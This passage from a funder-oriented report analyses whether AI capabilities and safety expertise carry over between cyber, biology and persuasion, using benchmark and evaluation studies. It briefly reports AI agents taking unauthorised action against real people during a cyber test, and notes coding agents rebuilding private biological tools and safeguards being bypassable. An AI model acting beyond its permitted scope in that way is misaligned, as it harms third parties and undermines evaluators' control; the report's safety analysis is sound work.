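AI is much less reliable at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, also from August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two safety proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would average 50%, and with so few pairs it would reach 60% about one time in 25. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. So there is little sign yet that better models alone will solve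 this problem.

For now, a funder who relies on AI to do research will still need experienced people to choose the problems and recognise good answers. Those people are already scarce, and they would become more of a bottleneck if AI multiplied the proposals they had to read.

Faster research would shorten the 30-month programme. If AI halved the time needed for training and built tests five times as fast, while recruiting and putting defences in place took as long as before, the total would fall to about 21 months. That is still two months too long for a capability that doubles every 4.7 months. If AI also sped up the dangerous capability, so that it doubled every 2.9 months, the warning time would be less than 12 months. The programme would then be late even if training and building tests took no time.

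AI could shorten the last step too, especially where the defence is software. It can search an organisation's programs for old cryptography and help rewrite them. It can also catch some mistakes early. Anthropic found the weakness in HAWK while the scheme was still a proposal. A weakness is far easier to deal with at that stage than after millions of devices depend on the scheme. Hospitals would still have to buy new equipment and regulators would have to wait for vaccine trial results, so a funder should expect AI to cut lead times much more for software defences than for biological ones.

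## Do capabilities and skills carry over between domains?

A funder could also save time by reassigning people who already work on another risk, or by treating fast growth in one capability as an early warning about the others. There is fairly good evidence that abilities in coding, mathematics and scientific reasoning have risen together. The skills used in safety work carry over less well, especially to biology and persuasion.

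### A shared factor in test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed a single general ability to explain it. Researchers now look for something similar in AI models. They take a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, or standard test, and find the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for the most variation between models. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component.

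How much it accounts for depends on how closely the tests agree. If each of n tests has a correlation of r with every other, the first component's share of the variation is:

share = (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

The first principal component explains only 8% of the variance in scores across 12 unrelated tests, but 54% if the tests all correlate with each other at 0.5. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that it explained about half the variance in real benchmark scores. Every benchmark had a positive weight on this component, so models that did better on one benchmark generally did better on the others.

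Epoch also gives each model a single overall score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the approach, which places models and benchmarks on one scale. In its basic form, the index uses this curve:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch chose the values of C, D and a that best predict all the observed scores. If models' skills were unrelated, one value of C per model would predict its scores badly, but Epoch found a very good match across 39 benchmarks.

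Comparing benchmarks in pairs gives a similar picture. Epoch AI measured how far each pair ranks models in the same order, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (Epoch's write-up swaps the last two figures in one place, but the gap is small either way.)

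The number of factors a study finds depends on which tests it includes. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023. One found three separate factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), and the other found only a general factor. The blog suggests that such conflicts arise partly because the tests cover too few abilities.

Epoch's data have the same weakness for studying AI risks. None of the 12 benchmarks with the most weight in the first component measures persuasion or practical laboratory work. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index also contained almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch had to add 34 to build a cyber version. The shared factor therefore provides good evidence about coding, mathematics and reasoning, but hardly any about persuasion.

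### Similar rankings, different speeds

Two capabilities can be closely correlated and still grow at very different rates. Suppose every new model is better than the last at two tasks, but the time horizon doubles every 3 months on one and every 20 months on the other. The models rank in the same order on both tasks, so the rank correlation is 1. After two years, one horizon has grown 256-fold and the other 2.3-fold.

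Differences this large do occur. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks and found that they doubled about every 3 months for a mathematics contest and every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. Most of the other results were closer together, with horizons for software, mathematics and science questions all between about 50 and 200 minutes and doubling every 2 to 6 months. This fits the later British finding that cyber and software horizons double at nearly the same rate.

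The wide range of release dates also inflates the correlations. Some benchmarks have scores for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, and Epoch points out that models so far apart will rank in much the same order on almost any test. But a funder needs to know whether an unusually large gain in one capability tends to come with an unusually large gain in another. Epoch's separate indexes for mathematics, software and cyber can show a one-off jump in one domain, but they can't show which domain grows faster in the long run, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

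METR also found that models' time horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, but were growing at a similar rate. At one doubling every four months, 50-fold growth takes about 23 months, so this ability was roughly two years behind. A capability that far behind could look harmless while following the same path as the more advanced ones.

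A two-year lag would give useful warning but would be too short for the 30-month programme described earlier. METR also had too few domains with short horizons to tell whether such domains usually catch up.

### Does general ability rise by itself?

Epoch suggests two explanations for the shared factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it makes a model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the skills are independent but rise together because AI companies pay to improve all of them. Benchmark scores could look the same in both worlds.

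If the deep explanation is right, progress in coding would eventually make models better at biology or persuasion, even if no company worked on those skills. If the contingent explanation is right, a capability could stay flat for years and then rise quickly once a company started collecting the right training data. Companies have a commercial reason to do this for biology, since drug makers would pay for a better model.

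Epoch found some evidence for the contingent explanation in a second, much smaller component. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Claude models, which explains the "Claudiness" in the title. Epoch considers this component only borderline significant, but the pattern fits Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents.

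Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that two recent models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, performed in mathematics within one point of their general level, a smaller gap than for earlier models. This could be because general ability eventually carries over to neglected skills, or because Anthropic began working harder on mathematics.

Reinforcement learning is a likely reason for uneven progress, because some results are much easier to reward than others. A computer can check within seconds whether a program passes its tests or an equation has the right solution. Checking whether a cell culture survived takes days, and checking whether a voter's opinion changed requires asking the voter. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. The abilities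 that are easiest to measure may therefore grow fastest.

Two recent tests by Epoch illustrate the difference. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with a difficult strategy video game to winning over 90% of runs at its basic level. But after giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, Epoch concluded that the models could not yet automate its jobs. METR found a similar divide when it compared checkable work with work that calls for judgement.

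AI agents do some kinds of scientific work better than others. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared AI agents with PhD biologists. The agents consistently matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical procedures, but had mixed results on tasks that required biological creativity. According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*, agents can update and speed up old scientific programs, but much of the work shifts to checking whether the results are right.

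None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. To do that, researchers could take two copies of one model, train only one further on coding, and test both on biology and persuasion. If the extra training improved all three abilities, progress in coding would be a much better warning of progress in the other two.

### From coding to biology

The most direct evidence of spillover comes from *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, October 2026). *ReproBAIT* tested whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools, specialised models that scientists use for work such as designing proteins. It reported that agents matched selected functions of two simpler tools, but no agent clearly reproduced the most complex of the three.

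This test is good evidence that ordinary commercial progress can also add to biological capability, because companies improve coding agents mainly to write software. Muthupandiyan and colleagues expect agents to get better at rebuilding such tools without training for it. However, the test covered only part of what three tools do, and the agents may have remembered some published details. It therefore supports partial spillover but doesn't measure how much biological ability rises with coding ability.

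Even partial spillover could weaken an existing defence. Some developers keep a biological tool private to prevent misuse, and AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) warns that this protection may fail if agents can reconstruct the tool from public information. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that coding agents are making the safeguards on biological models more fragile, though it rates the risk from the model it examined as most likely low. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, adds that agents and biological tools may have combined abilities that testing each alone would miss, so a biology team that ignored progress in coding could miss a danger in its own domain.

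Practical skill is hard to learn from text, which may limit how far language models' capabilities carry over to laboratory work. In a 2025 study, language models helped beginners in the laboratory less than some people had feared. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so the beginners' lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. Newer models gave more accurate advice, so part of the barrier may shrink as models improve.

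Mathematical skill may similarly have carried over to codebreaking, since general skill at proofs could help a model find weaknesses in cryptography. There is no comparable test for persuasion.

### Which safety skills transfer?

Software for running tests transfers well. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, a general framework for testing language models, and researchers used it to run the biological tools study with SecureBio. The institute has also published programs that help evaluators follow what an agent did and decide when further test runs would add little. Cyber and biology teams can both use these tools and the same statistical methods.

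Secure test environments are also useful in several domains. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its agents took unauthorised action against real people during a cyber test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that several of its teams then worked on tighter internet controls, real-time monitoring and safer test designs. A biology team whose agents need internet access can benefit from the same controls. However, when teams share controls, one weakness can interrupt work in several domains.

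Protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, is probably the safety work that carries over best between domains. A thief who copied a model's weights could try to remove its safeguards against every kind of misuse, so the same locks and access controls protect against cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation. They don't prevent misuse of models that anyone can already download.

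Misuse monitoring carries over partly between domains. A company can use one system to collect suspicious conversations, suspend accounts and investigate networks of users, and Anthropic's misuse report covered seven areas of harm. But the company still has to decide what counts as dangerous in each area. The UK AI Security Institute found that the safeguards on the most strongly protected models were much harder to bypass for some categories of malicious request than for others, so a company with good safeguards against biological misuse may have weaker ones against fraud.

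A defence can also lose some of its value when researchers move it to another kind of model. Developers can remove dangerous material from a language model's training data so that the model never learns it. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) tested this on protein models and found that it was effective and selective, but might not last if someone trained the model further. To test this, the institute needed people who understood both the training method and the biology.

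### Expertise that stays in its domain

Laboratory knowledge is the clearest example of a skill that doesn't transfer. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that inexperience is weak protection against biological misuse. A software tester could run the same models and save every answer, but would struggle to tell which mistakes would ruin an experiment.

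In the biological tools study, for example, one agent scored about as well as the original on the most complex tool, but it had only returned known protein structures and had not built a tool that could generate new ones. Someone looking only at the score might have reported a success.

Contacts are also hard to transfer between domains. A team that finds a serious software flaw needs to know who maintains the program and how to warn them privately, while a team that finds a biological danger needs people in public health who will take an unexpected call seriously. The UK AI Security Institute works with Britain's cybersecurity agency on cyber defence and with SecureBio on biological tools, which suggests that even a large government body needs different partners for each domain. Little systematic evidence exists on how long such relationships take to build, but a new grant can't create them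 immediately.

Experience running experiments on people carries over to some domains more than others. A persuasion team knows how to recruit thousands of participants, assign them to groups at random and get ethical approval. Some of this experience would be useful to a biology team studying how much AI helps beginners, but the biology team would also need a laboratory, safety training and weeks of supervision for each participant. A cyber team that tests models only on practice networks has little need for this experience.

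Partial transfer can shorten a programme without making it short enough. Suppose that in the earlier 30-month example, shared software cuts the time needed to build tests from 6 months to 2. Moving existing staff saves the 6 months of recruiting, and also the 9 months of training if they need no retraining:

| What transfers | Total lead time | Compared with a 19-month warning time |
|---|---|---|
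| Nothing | 30 months | 11 months late |
| Test software | 26 months | 7 months late |
| Test software, and staff who need full retraining | 20 months | 1 month late |
| Test software, and staff who need no retraining | 11 months | 8 months early |

How well skills carry over depends most on retraining. Nine months may be enough to teach a good engineer to run biological tests that someone else has designed, but it won't make them a virologist. A funder who plans to move staff should therefore ask which jobs the staff could do on arrival.

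Transfer can also make small standing teams cheaper. Suppose five domains each need 10 people, 6 of whom do work that is much the same in every domain, such as engineering, security and statistics. Separate teams would employ 50 people. If a central group of 12 could do all the common work, each domain would need only its 4 specialists, and the total would fall to 32. The UK AI Security Institute similarly combines engineering and red-teaming groups with specialists in chemistry, biology and AI's influence on people.

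### Putting the answers together

The table treats each question as having a yes-or-no answer, which simplifies the evidence but makes the consequences for a funder easier to see.

| | Safety skills transfer | Safety skills do not transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities rise together | Following growth costs little, but all domains may need people at once | Every domain needs its own team |
| Capabilities move independently | Following growth costs little, because people can move when another domain speeds up | The odds of revival decide which domains get a team |

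If skills transfer, money spent on the fastest-growing domain also trains people for the others. This transfer is most valuable when capabilities move independently. Suppose two domains each need 40 people when their danger peaks. The same 40 people can handle both if the peaks come at different times, but the funder needs 80 if they come together. Capabilities that rise together can still become dangerous at different times if one starts further behind or only becomes dangerous at a higher level.

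If AI capabilities rise together but safety researchers' skills don't transfer between domains, growth in cyber capability is a warning that biological capability may grow too. That is a reason to hire biologists, and moving money from their salaries to cyber defence would be the wrong response. If capabilities grow independently, a funder can't use growth in one to predict growth in another, and has to estimate how likely each stalled capability is to start growing again.

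Different domains seem to belong in different cells. Cyberattack and loss of control are probably close to the top left. Both depend heavily on what agents can do with software, and people who can build secure test environments and read agents' records are useful in both. Their skills don't fully carry over, though, because patching a hospital's computers and studying a model's goals are different jobs.

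AI models' coding ability already carries over in part to biology, but laboratory knowledge and public health contacts largely don't carry over. A biology team is therefore worth keeping even when models' scores on biological tests look flat. That team should also retest whenever general ability jumps. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on Epoch's index, above what an earlier trend would have predicted. A result like that is a good reason to rerun the biological tests within weeks.

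Persuasion is the hardest to place. Its experiments need specialist skills, which puts it on the right-hand side, but nobody has shown whether persuasive ability rises with the general factor. Researchers could find out fairly cheaply by giving the same conversation test to models with a wide range of index scores. The models should all have been released within a few months of each other, so that any correlation isn't due to release dates. Until researchers do this, the odds of revival are the better guide to how large a persuasion team should be.
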